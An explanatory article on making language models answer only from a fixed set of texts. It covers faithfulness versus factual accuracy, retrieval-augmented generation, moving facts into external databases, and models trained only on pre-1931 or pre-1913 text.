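# Keeping a language model to a fixed set of texts, and what broad pretraining adds

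## What it means to answer only from a fixed set of texts

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, and with further training it can hold a conversation and answer questions. People often want one that answers only from a chosen body of texts (the *designated texts*), such as a syllabus, a company's manuals, a legal code or everything printed before 1913. Imagine, for instance, an assistant for a first course in astronomy that may use the course textbook and nothing else. The book is *Astronomy*, a free introductory text, and one page of it is enough for an example: OpenStax's *12.1 Ring and Moon Systems Introduced*, with a copyright date of January 2022. (The assistant has to stay imaginary, because OpenStax does not allow anyone to put the book into a language model without written permission.)

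A student asks which way Triton, Neptune's largest moon, orbits its planet. According to the page, Triton is in a retrograde orbit, meaning it travels from east to west. Another student asks how many known moons Neptune has. The page lists 14, but this is out of date, and NASA's *Neptune Moons Facts* lists 16. Someone else asks what the James Webb Space Telescope found near Uranus in February 2025. A book from 2022 can't contain the answer, which according to NASA is a previously unknown moon, about six miles across, that brings the total for Uranus to 29.

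The question about Triton is easy. How the assistant should handle the other two depends on whether its owner wants it to follow the book even where the book is wrong.

### Faithful answers and true answers

*Faithfulness* means that an answer agrees with the designated texts, and *factual accuracy* means that it agrees with the world. An answer can have either one without the other, because the texts may be wrong or incomplete.

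| Question | Answer | Faithful to the book? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which way does Triton orbit? | East to west | Yes | Yes |
| How many known moons has Neptune? | 14 | Yes | No |
| How many known moons has Neptune? | 16 | No | Yes |
| What did Webb find near Uranus? | A small new moon | No | Yes |
| What did Webb find near Uranus? | "The textbook does not cover this" | Yes | Yes |

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, put the distinction into symbols. Let R be the reference text, let c stand for any single claim in an answer, and let R ⊨ c mean that R gives enough evidence for c. Then:

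- an answer is unfaithful if it has at least one claim c for which R ⊭ c;
- an answer is factually incorrect if it has at least one claim c for which R ⊨ ¬c (the reference contradicts it), or which is specific enough to check and untrue.

The two tests disagree about an answer that adds something true that the reference lacks, such as the Webb moon. With the textbook as R, no number of moons for Neptune passes the test of correctness, because "16" contradicts the book and "14" is untrue. Valjakka and colleagues' definition makes sense for the quiz datasets they wrote it for, where the reference answer is supposed to be right. An ageing textbook may be out of date, so factual accuracy, as defined above, leaves the book out altogether. An answer can still be both faithful and true if it is worded as a claim about the book, as in "The 2022 textbook has 14 known moons for Neptune."

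There are good reasons to want an assistant that answers 14, even though it may look like a worse version of one that answers 16. A reader can trace its answer to a page and check it, which matters a great deal to a lawyer or an auditor. A teacher may need answers that fit the syllabus and the exam, and a religious community may want its own doctrine without other material from the internet. Historians would like to get answers from a period's writings without hindsight. Anyone testing a model's forecasting needs to be sure that the model has no information about the outcome. A "prediction", as if from 2022, that astronomers will find another moon of Uranus is worthless if the training text included the announcement.

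An answer can follow from a text without appearing in it. For example, the page lists 79 known moons for Jupiter, at least 82 for Saturn, 27 for Uranus and 14 for Neptune, so the four giant planets have at least 202 between them, though the page never gives that total. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) calls a sentence "implicitly supported" when the document entails it without stating it outright. The paper does not count knowledge of the language itself (vocabulary, grammar, meaning, conventions of use) as outside knowledge. That seems unavoidable, since a model without such knowledge could not read the page.

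Some knowledge is hard to classify as either knowing the language or knowing astronomy. A student might ask why Triton's backward orbit suggests that Neptune captured it. If the page makes that suggestion without explaining the mechanics, a useful answer needs some physics. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2026) sorts tasks by the prior knowledge they require. Copying a sentence from a passage requires none, while answering from the passage in other words takes some inference, which may draw indirectly on what the model learned in training. Someone has to decide how much of that is acceptable, and the decision will differ between a tutor and a legal search tool.

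The faithful response to the Webb question is *abstention*, which means declining to answer, for instance because the designated texts do not contain the answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) describes what buyers of document-based assistants think they are getting as "answer from my documents or say you cannot". But an assistant can also abstain when it should not. If it had declined the Triton question, it would have said nothing false about Triton but would have failed the student. In *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question-answering systems for companies, a response that admits to missing evidence can count as faithful and still be incorrect if the question was answerable. An assistant can also avoid a question with a vague answer such as "Neptune has several moons", which is faithful and true but useless.

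### Stored knowledge and supplied text

The assistant can get a fact from stored knowledge or from supplied text. *Stored knowledge*, which papers usually call parametric knowledge, consists of the facts a model can produce from its weights alone. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output. *Supplied text*, usually called context, consists of the documents in the model's input when it answers. *Closed-book answering* relies on stored knowledge, with no supplied text. *Grounded answering* relies on supplied text, which must support every claim. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tests the two abilities separately, because a model that summarises a document well may be poor at recalling facts, and vice versa.

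The standard for grounded answering can be severe. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fails a whole answer if it contains a single informative claim that the prompt doesn't support. The model may not use outside knowledge, even where that knowledge conflicts with the document, so if the document says Neptune has 14 moons, only "14" would pass. The benchmark also disqualifies answers that do not properly address the request, which would rule out "several moons".

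A textbook or a company's archive may be too long or too expensive to put into the model's input for every question. The usual remedy is *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. Software divides the texts into passages and indexes them. For each question, it searches the index, picks the few passages that match best, and puts them in the model's input with the question and some instructions. The model then writes its answer. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) describes a campus tutor of this type that also uses course and module filters to decide which materials are eligible. RAG gives designers control over the evidence, but answers can still be wrong, because an assistant can link to a real passage and misread it.

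With RAG, the text supplied to the model may also leave out relevant parts of the designated texts. If the search misses the textbook's paragraph on Neptune and its moon Triton, an assistant might reply that "the textbook does not cover Triton." That answer is faithful to the passages in its input but wrong about the book.

The opposite failure is *leakage*, the appearance in a model or its answers of knowledge from outside the designated texts. If the astronomy assistant mentioned the Webb moon, that would be leakage, even if it were correct. Do Rosario and colleagues, who work for a vendor of RAG products, use "grounding violation" for any answer that the system's documents don't support, right or wrong, and "parametric leakage" when the answer comes from the model's training; on a small set of test questions, commercial products differed widely in how often they did this. Leakage also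 differs from invention, such as a made-up moon called Nerissa, which no text anywhere would support.

An answer is faithful if the texts support it, but it can still involve leakage if the model got it from somewhere else. It can be hard to tell from the outside where an answer came from. "East to west" is correct and appears in the book, but it also appears in many other texts about Triton, so a model might give that answer without using the page.

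The course assistant in *Stan* (Furst and Venkateshwaran, 2026) shows how easily this can happen. Furst and Venkateshwaran built it for a thermodynamics course at the University of Delaware. The software searches the index at the back of the textbook, passes the five best entries to a small model, and instructs the model to use only those. They consider outside additions "unlikely (though not impossible)", but their sample answer probably contains one. Asked to "Explain fugacity", the model defined the term as "a measure of the tendency of a component to escape from a system". The five entries for that question contain index terms, page numbers and section titles but no definitions, so the model most likely produced the definition from its weights. The textbook may well have a similar one, but it was not in the supplied text.

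### Why the facts come with the language

Stored knowledge is there because of the way developers make language models. The first and largest stage is *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over a large body of text. For a text with tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and weights θ, training tries to make this sum small:

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

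Each term is a penalty, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. Take the sentence "Triton circles Neptune in a retrograde orbit". After "in a", grammar rules out most words, and knowledge of astronomy makes "retrograde" more likely. A model that has learned the grammar but not the astronomy still incurs a penalty there. Training reduces the penalty by adjusting the weights, and the formula doesn't distinguish adjustments that encode grammar from those that encode facts about Triton.

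*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls knowledge in ordinary pretraining "completely indistinguishable" from linguistic and reasoning skills, both in how a model acquires it and in how the weights represent it. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) adds that it is very hard to update the facts without disturbing the language, or vice versa. The 2025 paper does separate two sorts of knowledge by content. That Napoleon had a mother and was born in some place at some time is general knowledge that carries over to other people, while the date, the town and his mother's name are specific to him. The general knowledge is close to what it takes to understand a sentence about anybody's birth, so it is not obvious that one would want to remove it.

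*Post-training* comes next and turns the pretrained model into one that follows instructions and converses. Developers train it on examples of good answers, then reward the better answers it produces. Jacovi and colleagues note that this can steer a model towards accuracy, sometimes at the expense of qualities such as creativity. It can also make the model more likely to follow an instruction like "use only the textbook". But post-training adjusts the same weights, so a fact the model has been trained not to mention may still be stored in them.

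The astronomy assistant needs broad pretraining to understand a badly phrased question and explain a retrograde orbit in plain words, but the text it learns this from may also mention Neptune's other two moons.

### Three places to set the limit

A developer can train a model from scratch on only the designated texts. In principle this is the most reliable way to keep other facts out of its answers, because the model cannot leak a fact that was never in its training text. But one textbook is far too little text to learn English from, so in practice the limit has to be wider, and it is often a date. The *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which no text is meant to be in a model's training data, and some developers have trained models with cutoffs many decades in the past. A cutoff of January 2022 would keep Webb's moon out of the astronomy assistant, provided that no later text slipped in,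 but it would also allow every other astronomy book published by then. Such a model can still make things up. In closed-book use it also has no page to cite, and it needs more training when a new edition of the textbook comes out.

**In an external store of facts.** The developer changes pretraining so that specific facts go into a database instead of the weights. Zhao and colleagues use software to mark facts in the training text as triples, for example (Neptune, known moons) → 14, and copy them into the database. The sum above then skips the tokens of the marked value, so training doesn't reward memorising 14, and the model learns to issue a lookup at that point. When the model answers a question, the software runs the lookup and inserts the result. Feldman and colleagues replace the triples with snippets of free text, each tied to a source document.

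This design is meant to produce a model with general language ability whose facts an editor can inspect, correct or delete. When Neptune's moon count changes, someone edits one entry. In principle, one could pretrain a model this way on a wide corpus and then attach a store containing only the astronomy textbook. The model could still draw on facts that the marking software missed and on the general knowledge that Zhao and colleagues deliberately leave in the weights. *KARLA* (2026) is a related design for users who already have a knowledge base and want answers from it.

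**In the instructions and documents at answer time.** The cheapest method is to take an existing model, supply the textbook or passages from it, and tell the model to use nothing else. The test prompts of Jacovi and colleagues use a typical wording, "Do not rely on external knowledge or sources". Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, recommends an explicit instruction of this kind and explicit permission to say "I don't know". This method should keep the full ability of a broadly trained model and give readers passages they can check, and a new edition of the book requires only a new file. But retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), as Feldman and colleagues point out, leaves the model's factual knowledge in its weights, so the assistant is limited only by an instruction that the model may not follow.

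Zhao and colleagues suggest combining these approaches by running RAG on top of a model with an external store, because a store of short facts works poorly for questions that need a long passage or several steps of reasoning.

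## Can language ability be separated from stored facts?

An external store of facts is only useful if a model can learn the language without also learning the facts. One way to test whether it can is to train the same kind of model on increasing amounts of text and see which abilities it learns first.

### What grammar, facts and reasoning need

Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues made this comparison in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2021), using RoBERTa, a 2019 model that learns by filling in blanked-out words instead of predicting the next one. They tested twelve versions trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion words of Wikipedia and self-published books, along with the original, which was trained on about 30 billion words.

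BLiMP tests a model's grammar with 67,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair differ by a single edit that makes one of them unacceptable, such as changing "Nobody ate more than two cookies" to "Nobody ate at least two cookies". A model gets the pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. With 100 million words of training, accuracy was within 9 points of human accuracy, and increasing the training to 30 billion words added only 6 points. Learning subject-verb agreement took only about 10 million words.

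Facts took much longer. On LAMA, a set of over 50,000 fill-in-the-blank statements, most scores rose fastest after 100 million words, and many were still rising at 30 billion. A test of commonsense reasoning hardly moved before 1 billion. The same was true of standard language-understanding tasks, such as answering a yes/no question about a passage. There the model has the passage in front of it, so it evidently needs something besides grammar and besides the fact in question. (The 30-billion-word version also had news and web pages in its training text, so some of its advantage may come from variety.)

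The BabyLM challenge, an annual competition to train models on about as much language as a child hears, has since made the small end of this range a research field. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two standard limits of 100 million and 10 million words for the fourth edition and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. According to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), the best English BLiMP score on the leaderboard on 6 May 2026 was 80.75%, though this was not the final standing. SmolLM2-135M, a small general model, scores 79% on BLiMP after training on two trillion tokens. The two tests may differ in their details, but 100 million words are clearly enough to learn most of English grammar as BLiMP measures it.

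Corpora as small as BabyLM's are not enough to train an assistant. The organisers of the 2025 challenge wanted to test entries by prompting them instead of training them further on each task. They gave up the idea because the corpus is too small for robust in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the input alone (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). They cite Olsson and colleagues, who found that the attention circuits behind this ability form only after a model has seen 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. An assistant that answers from supplied text needs a very similar ability, because it has to apply an instruction to an unfamiliar passage.

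Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez (2025), in *Towards Fundamental Language Models*, varied model size instead of the amount of text. They tested 23 open models, from 135 million to 32 billion parameters, on linguistic competence (word senses, grammar and meaning), reading a supplied passage, and recalling facts without one. Scores rose with the logarithm of size, but recall rose twice as steeply as linguistic competence (slopes of 0.059 and 0.029). Ten times as many parameters went with about 14 more points on recall and 7 on linguistic competence. They conclude that a compact model could handle the language while external tools supply the facts.

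Their averages hide large differences between tasks, though. Grammar scores rise only slightly with size, from 79% for the smallest model to 83% for Qwen2.5-32B, one of the two largest. But on tests of meaning, such as whether one sentence follows from another, the same two models score 41% and 81%, a wider gap than in recall. Reading scores look flat partly because of MultiRC, which asks questions about short paragraphs. The smallest model scores 56% on it and Qwen2.5-32B scores 14%, which seems more likely to come from a problem with the prompt or the scoring than from a large model being unable to read a paragraph. Without MultiRC, the reading average in the Qwen2.5 family rises from 64% at half a billion parameters to 84% at 32 billion. So a small model can have good grammar, but larger models are still better at working out what a text implies.

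Reasoning further complicates the separation of language ability from stored facts. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis and colleagues (2024) estimated how strongly each document in a 2.5-billion-token sample of pretraining text influenced particular answers from two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For factual questions, the influential documents mostly differed from one question to the next and often contained the answer. For three kinds of simple mathematics problem, a document that influenced one answer tended to influence answers to other problems of the same kind. These documents usually did not contain the answer, but many demonstrated a method, in formulas or code.

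The models were not solving the problems by looking up stored answers, which is encouraging for separating ability from stored facts. But the methods they used are spread over a great many documents that also contain facts, so a developer who removes those documents to get rid of the facts loses the methods too. The study covered only mathematics, so it is unclear whether the same holds for reasoning about subjects such as law or history.

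### How many facts fit in the weights

A small model is not necessarily an ignorant one. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much a model can hold by inventing people, up to 20 million of them, and giving each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. A choice among n equally likely options carries log₂ n bits of information, so the details of one person come to

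log₂ 67,200 + log₂ 200 + log₂ 300 + log₂ 100 + log₂ 263 ≈ 47 bits.

They turned these details into short biographies, trained models from scratch on only those biographies, and used the models' accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits the weights had to contain. The result was close to 2 bits per parameter for almost every size and shape of model. A model with 100 million parameters could therefore remember roughly four million of these people, and it could answer questions about them as well as recite their details.

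To reach 2 bits, each fact had to appear about 1,000 times in training, though the wording could vary. With 100 appearances, capacity fell to 1 bit. Adding text without useful facts reduced it further. When such text made up seven of every eight tokens, capacity fell by a factor of 20 for facts that appeared 100 times, but by a factor of only 1.3 for facts that appeared 1,000 times. If web text behaves in the same way, a broadly trained model will retain famous facts much more reliably than obscure ones, and the famous ones will be more likely to leak.

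By this estimate, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a similar range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, citing a 2025 figure of about 3.6 from Morris and colleagues. That figure covers all memorised training data, not just facts a model can use in an answer, so it may not conflict with the lower estimate of 2 bits. The same paper cites a less optimistic estimate from Lu and colleagues (2024) that memorising every fact in the Wikidata database would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data.

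### Fifty textbooks, read 14,000 times

Suppose a developer gives up on the single astronomy book and assembles fifty textbooks of 150,000 words each. That makes 7.5 million words, or about 10 million tokens. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, which for a model with 7 billion parameters means 140 billion tokens. (Recent small models get far more than this.) To reach that number with only the fifty books, the model would have to read them

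140,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 14,000 times.

Rereading helps at first. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as fresh text, after which the benefit of each further pass shrinks towards nothing. They fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much as the repeated text:

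D′ = U + U·r·(1 − e^(−R/r))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and r is a constant estimated at about 15. With 10 million unique tokens and 13,999 repeats, the exponential term is effectively zero and D′ is about 160 million tokens, roughly a thousandth of the intended 140 billion. That is about 120 million words, a little more than the larger BabyLM corpus, so the model might learn most of English grammar and not much else. This calculation extrapolates far beyond the range of the experiments, and 160 million is probably too high, since a model this large would start to overfit long before the last pass.

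Other studies also find that repeating text helps, though they disagree about when the benefit ends. Zhang and colleagues mention in the 2020 preprint of their paper that T5, a Google model, did about as well on language tasks with 500 million words read many times as with 34 billion words. It did clearly worse with only about 8 million words, close to the size of the fifty textbooks. More passes also improved scores in the 2024 BabyLM challenge, but Charpentier and colleagues capped them at ten the following year, partly because children don't learn by rereading the same text dozens or hundreds of times. Better training methods can also reduce the amount of data needed. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* (2025), Kim and colleagues combined much stronger regularisation, which discourages overfitting, with averaging over several models, and matched their baseline with about five times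 less data. That saving is large, but much smaller than the fifty textbooks' roughly thousandfold shortfall.

The 1,000 exposures worked well for the invented biographies because the wording changed each time and the only goal was to memorise the facts. Showing the model identical textbook pages 14,000 times would be bad because it could learn the pages by heart. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each token of text carries at most 17 bits, so all fifty books fit into 170 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the model has room for 14 billion bits, about 80 times as much, so it could bring the training penalty close to zero by storing every sentence.

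A smaller model would have less room for this, but by the same rule of thumb, 10 million tokens suit a model with only half a million parameters, which is far too few for conversation. In practice, developers either add more texts to the corpus or start from a general model and train it further on the books.

### Moving the facts into a database

The alternative is to train on the large corpus but keep its facts out of the weights. Zhao and colleagues first called models built this way Large Memory Language Models and later renamed them Limited Memory Language Models (LMLMs). The procedure has three steps.

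1. **Marking the facts.** GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, marked the facts in 1,000 documents. Two copies of a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, learned from these examples. One filtered out bad markings, and the other then marked the whole corpus, about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. In "Napoleon was born on August 15th, 1769", for example, it inserts a lookup for (Napoleon, birth date) just before the date. The result was a database of 54.6 million triples.
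2. **Masking the values.** Training skips the looked-up values when it adds up the penalties. The model pays nothing for failing to predict "August 15th, 1769", but it does pay for failing to ask for the date.
3. **Looking up.** When the finished model writes the token that starts a lookup, it goes on to write an entity and a relation. Software finds the database entry closest in meaning, provided it is close enough, and pastes in the value. The model then continues the sentence.

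Zhao and colleagues compared the largest LMLM, which has 382 million parameters, with an ordinary model of the same size and design, trained on the same text without lookups. In the main test, FactScore, a model writes short biographies, and its score is the percentage of their individual claims that a trusted source supports. The LMLM scored 31.9 and the ordinary model 14.0. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, scored 34.0. On five tests of general language understanding, the LMLMs did about as well as their ordinary counterparts.

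The comparison with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) was mixed. At 355 million parameters, the LMLM scored 23.9 on biographies, compared with 20.1 for a model that received four Wikipedia articles with each question. On T-REx, where the task is to complete a factual statement, RAG scored much higher, with 75.8% against 58.7%. The comparison may not be fair to RAG, because the scores listed for the plain model without retrieval come from OpenAI's published GPT-2, not from the model trained on the same Wikipedia text.

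The design does best at deleting facts. The TOFU benchmark contains questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and the task is to make a model forget some of them without damaging the rest. Zhao and colleagues deleted the relevant database entries, 5% of the data. A statistical test then could not distinguish the model from one that had never seen those authors, and its other abilities were unchanged. The best competing method, which retrains the weights, reduced the model's general ability somewhat. But TOFU is easier than deleting real facts, because its authors are fictitious and no other text mentions them. A real fact may appear in thousands of documents, in forms that the marking software misses.

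Two designs from 2026 take the idea further. In Co-LMLM, by Feldman and colleagues, the model produces a special marker instead of writing out a query. The software then uses the model's internal state at that point, a list of numbers, to search for a matching snippet of text. To make the search work, training adds a second objective that pulls this internal state towards the model's representation of a question with the same answer, and away from those of other questions. Snippets can hold information that doesn't fit an entity-relation-value triple, and the database built from Wikipedia grew to about 240 million entries.

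The gains are large for such small models. With 360 million parameters and training on Wikipedia alone, Co-LMLM answered 31.4% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general quiz, against 7.5% for an ordinary model. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of deliberately hard questions, the figures were 21.2% and 0.3%. A version trained on 90 billion tokens of web text reached 21.7% on SimpleQA Verified, about the same as GPT-4o mini and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5. That result reflects the value of a database more than the model's ability, since SimpleQA Verified is meant to measure what models know without looking anything up. On another quiz, PopQA, most of this version's errors came from retrieving the wrong snippet, and few came from misusing the right one.

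*KARLA* starts from finished Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, instead of pretraining from scratch. Its developers trained them further on about 37,000 paragraphs that GPT-5 mini had written from an existing knowledge base, with lookups included in the text. They masked the looked-up values, as in an LMLM. The smallest model's accuracy on rare-entity questions from PopQA rose from 16% to 79%, and the largest model reached 81%, so size made little difference when the models used lookups. The developers then replaced all the facts about 400 entities in the knowledge base with those of other entities, and a 4-billion-parameter model gave the new answer 96% of the time with no further training.

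### How clean the separation is

A strict user would want to know how many facts the model can still produce when it may not look anything up, and none of these results directly shows that. Zhao and colleagues and Feldman and colleagues both ran that test, but they present the drop in scores as evidence that the facts have moved out of the weights. For leakage, it is more informative to compare the model with its database off to an ordinary model.

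| Model and test | Ordinary model | Database on | Database off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 382M: FactScore | 14.0 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
| The same: T-REx | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 |
| Feldman and colleagues, 360M, Wikipedia: FactScore | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |
| The same: T-REx | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| The same: TriviaQA | 7.5 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
| Feldman and colleagues, 360M, web text: TriviaQA | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |

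The results on T-REx and in the last row suggest that masking keeps many facts out of the weights, since the model without its database scores well below the ordinary model. Its score still isn't close to zero, but some of that may be good guessing, since a sentence that starts "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian" has few likely endings. On FactScore, the model with its database off does about as well as the ordinary model, or better. FactScore measures the share of claims that are correct, so a model can raise its score by writing safer sentences, and the test may be a poor measure of what is in the weights. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains there.

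Another reason for caution is that the models trained this way from scratch have fewer than 400 million parameters, and models that small do little reasoning. Reasoning in larger models may depend on methods learned from many documents, and equal scores on five basic language tests at this scale don't show whether masking would damage that reasoning. Masking should in principle do less damage than removing whole documents, because the explanation around a masked date or name stays in the training text.

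That also means explanations stay in the weights. A triple can hold the direction of Triton's orbit but not why a backward orbit suggests Triton was captured. Co-LMLM's snippets are less restrictive, but its annotators aim for the shortest span that answers a question, so the database leaves out long arguments. An astronomy assistant built this way could still explain the capture from its general training, even if the textbook doesn't.

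The marking itself depends on broad pretraining. GPT-4o chose the first examples for Zhao and colleagues, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for Feldman and colleagues, so what goes into the database depends on what a general model labels as a fact. Errors can enter at this stage too. Feldman and colleagues reduce this risk by having their software mark stretches of the original text instead of rewriting it, so every database entry is a verbatim quotation.

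KARLA does not try to remove stored facts from the weights, since it starts from models that are already pretrained. With an empty knowledge base, its smallest version still got 18% on PopQA, slightly more than the unmodified Qwen3 model. Its training also deliberately made a tenth of the lookups fail, to teach the model to continue from memory. This is a problem for someone who wants answers only from the designated texts, although a failed lookup leaves a visible marker, and a developer could make the system abstain at that point instead.

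*KARLA* calls retrieval and stored knowledge "entangled rather than substitutable". To query a database usefully, a model has to recognise what the sentence is about and which relation matters, and both draw on knowledge of the world. The system normally adds a short description of the entity to the prompt. Without it, accuracy on PopQA fell by 13 to 23 points, even though the model could still look up the facts.

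## Models trained from scratch on texts from a limited period

Fifty textbooks are too few to train a conversational model on, but everything that survives in print from before 1931 may be enough. Several groups have now trained models only on text from before a chosen date, using the writing of a whole period as the fixed set.

Historians want such models because nobody can remove all knowledge of later events from a modern model. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth compare a modern model to a historian of the Munich Agreement of 1938, who cannot forget the war that followed. A prompt can instruct the model to answer as if it were 1938, but in their view no prompt can fully remove the hindsight. Economists have a similar problem when they use a modern model to test a trading strategy on old news.

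### How developers build them

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe what they believe is the largest historical model. They collected English books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931, because these works are in the public domain in the United States. They filtered the collection with a classifier that checked each document for short runs of words that don't fit the period. They trained the 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of this text and then taught it to converse, partly with questions and answers taken from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias.

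In April 2026, talkie's developers hoped to release a model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, that summer. They also estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. No larger version of talkie seems to have come out by early December 2026.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) chose an earlier cutoff, just before the First World War. Their corpus has 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, and nearly 98% of it comes from Harvard Library's scanned books. They also trained the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, on this corpus so that its vocabulary would not contain modern words. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters. Training took about 2.6 passes through the corpus, or 140 billion tokens in total.

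Ranke-4B, from Göttlich's group in Zurich, is a family of 4-billion-parameter models trained on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. One person can also train such models on a small scale. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained three Polish models on 6.7 billion tokens of text from 1800 to 1918. The largest has 349 million parameters, and the computing cost about $104.

Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, use much more recent text. Their source is FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens of English web text dated from 2013 onwards. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on a trillion of these tokens in chronological order, and saved a copy at the end of each year from 2013 to 2024. The copy from December 2016, for example, was trained on no text from 2017. An earlier family, ChronoGPT, has yearly versions from 1999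 to 2024, but with only 1.5 billion parameters.

### A twin trained on the web

To measure how the restriction affects performance, Levine and colleagues trained a second model on text from FineWeb, using the same architecture and amount of computation as for talkie. The two models score similarly on tests of basic language understanding and numeracy. On tests of knowledge, talkie scores much lower, as one would expect, since many of the questions concern things that nobody knew in 1930. When they removed those questions, the gap shrank by roughly half.

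Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest of the gap comes from bad scanning and the mix of subjects in old publications. A shortage of text probably isn't the cause, because talkie and its twin have the same design and used the same amount of computation, so they processed about the same number of tokens.

They also tested pairs of old-text and web-trained models on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. Each prompt included a few example programs, and each model had 100 attempts at every problem. The models trained on old text did far worse than the web-trained ones, which had seen code in training, but they did solve a few problems, and larger models solved more. Given a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places forward in the alphabet, talkie wrote the function that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus. The other correct solutions were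 all one-line programs or slight changes to an example.

This is in-context learning, which the BabyLM corpora were too small to produce reliably. Training on old text can evidently produce some of it, and talkie should find working from a supplied passage of English prose much easier than working with Python.

### Tests written in modern English

Luo and colleagues compared several historical models with two modern ones on two common tests. ARC has an easier and a harder set of multiple-choice questions from school science. In HellaSwag, the model reads the start of an everyday scene and picks which of four endings makes sense. Guessing would score about 25% on either test. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each model before any training in conversation.

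| Model | Parameters | Training text | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34B | 1837–1899 | 28.2 | 33.9 | 22.9 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM-v2 | 1.22B | 1800–1875 | 25.9 | 30.3 | 22.0 |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29B | to 1900 | 32.3 | 36.7 | 23.9 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24B | 1700–1913 | 36.1 | 43.3 | 27.9 |
| talkie | 13B | to 1930 | 49.8 | 55.8 | 35.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.55B | to 2019 | 48.8 | 50.8 | 28.2 |
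| Qwen3-4B | 4B | to 2025 | 65.9 | 77.4 | 51.6 |

The smallest historical models score close to chance. TypewriterLM has more than four times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, but trails it on two of the tests and roughly equals it on the third. Talkie has eight times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL and does slightly better. Its lead over TypewriterLM is hard to attribute to any one factor, since Talkie is larger, its training text covers 17 more years, and its training used about three times as much computation (estimated as parameters multiplied by tokens).

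Some of the gap comes from the tests themselves. HellaSwag uses contemporary web text, which is unfamiliar to a model from 1913 in both topic and style. To separate the effects of topic and style, Luo and colleagues first removed the questions that needed modern knowledge, which left 5,362 on subjects like cooking, fishing and looking after animals. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite some of these in older prose, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". The rewritten test has 2,048 questions.

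| Model | Original HellaSwag | Modern topics removed | Rewritten in older prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 32.3 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| TypewriterLM | 36.1 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| talkie | 49.8 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.9 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48.8 | 48.2 | 41.2 |

Removing modern topics made almost no difference, while changing the style made a large one. TypewriterLM goes from 30 points behind Qwen3-4B to 14 points behind, and talkie nearly catches up with it. (Talkie's own small gain from the rewriting is not statistically significant. Most of the change comes from Qwen3-4B's lower score.)

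The rewritten test isn't neutral either, because the modern models are reading unfamiliar prose. Claude may also have made some questions easier or harder, or written a caricature of older English. If it makes sense to speak of a real gap in common sense between TypewriterLM and Qwen3-4B, the gap is probably between 14 and 30 points.

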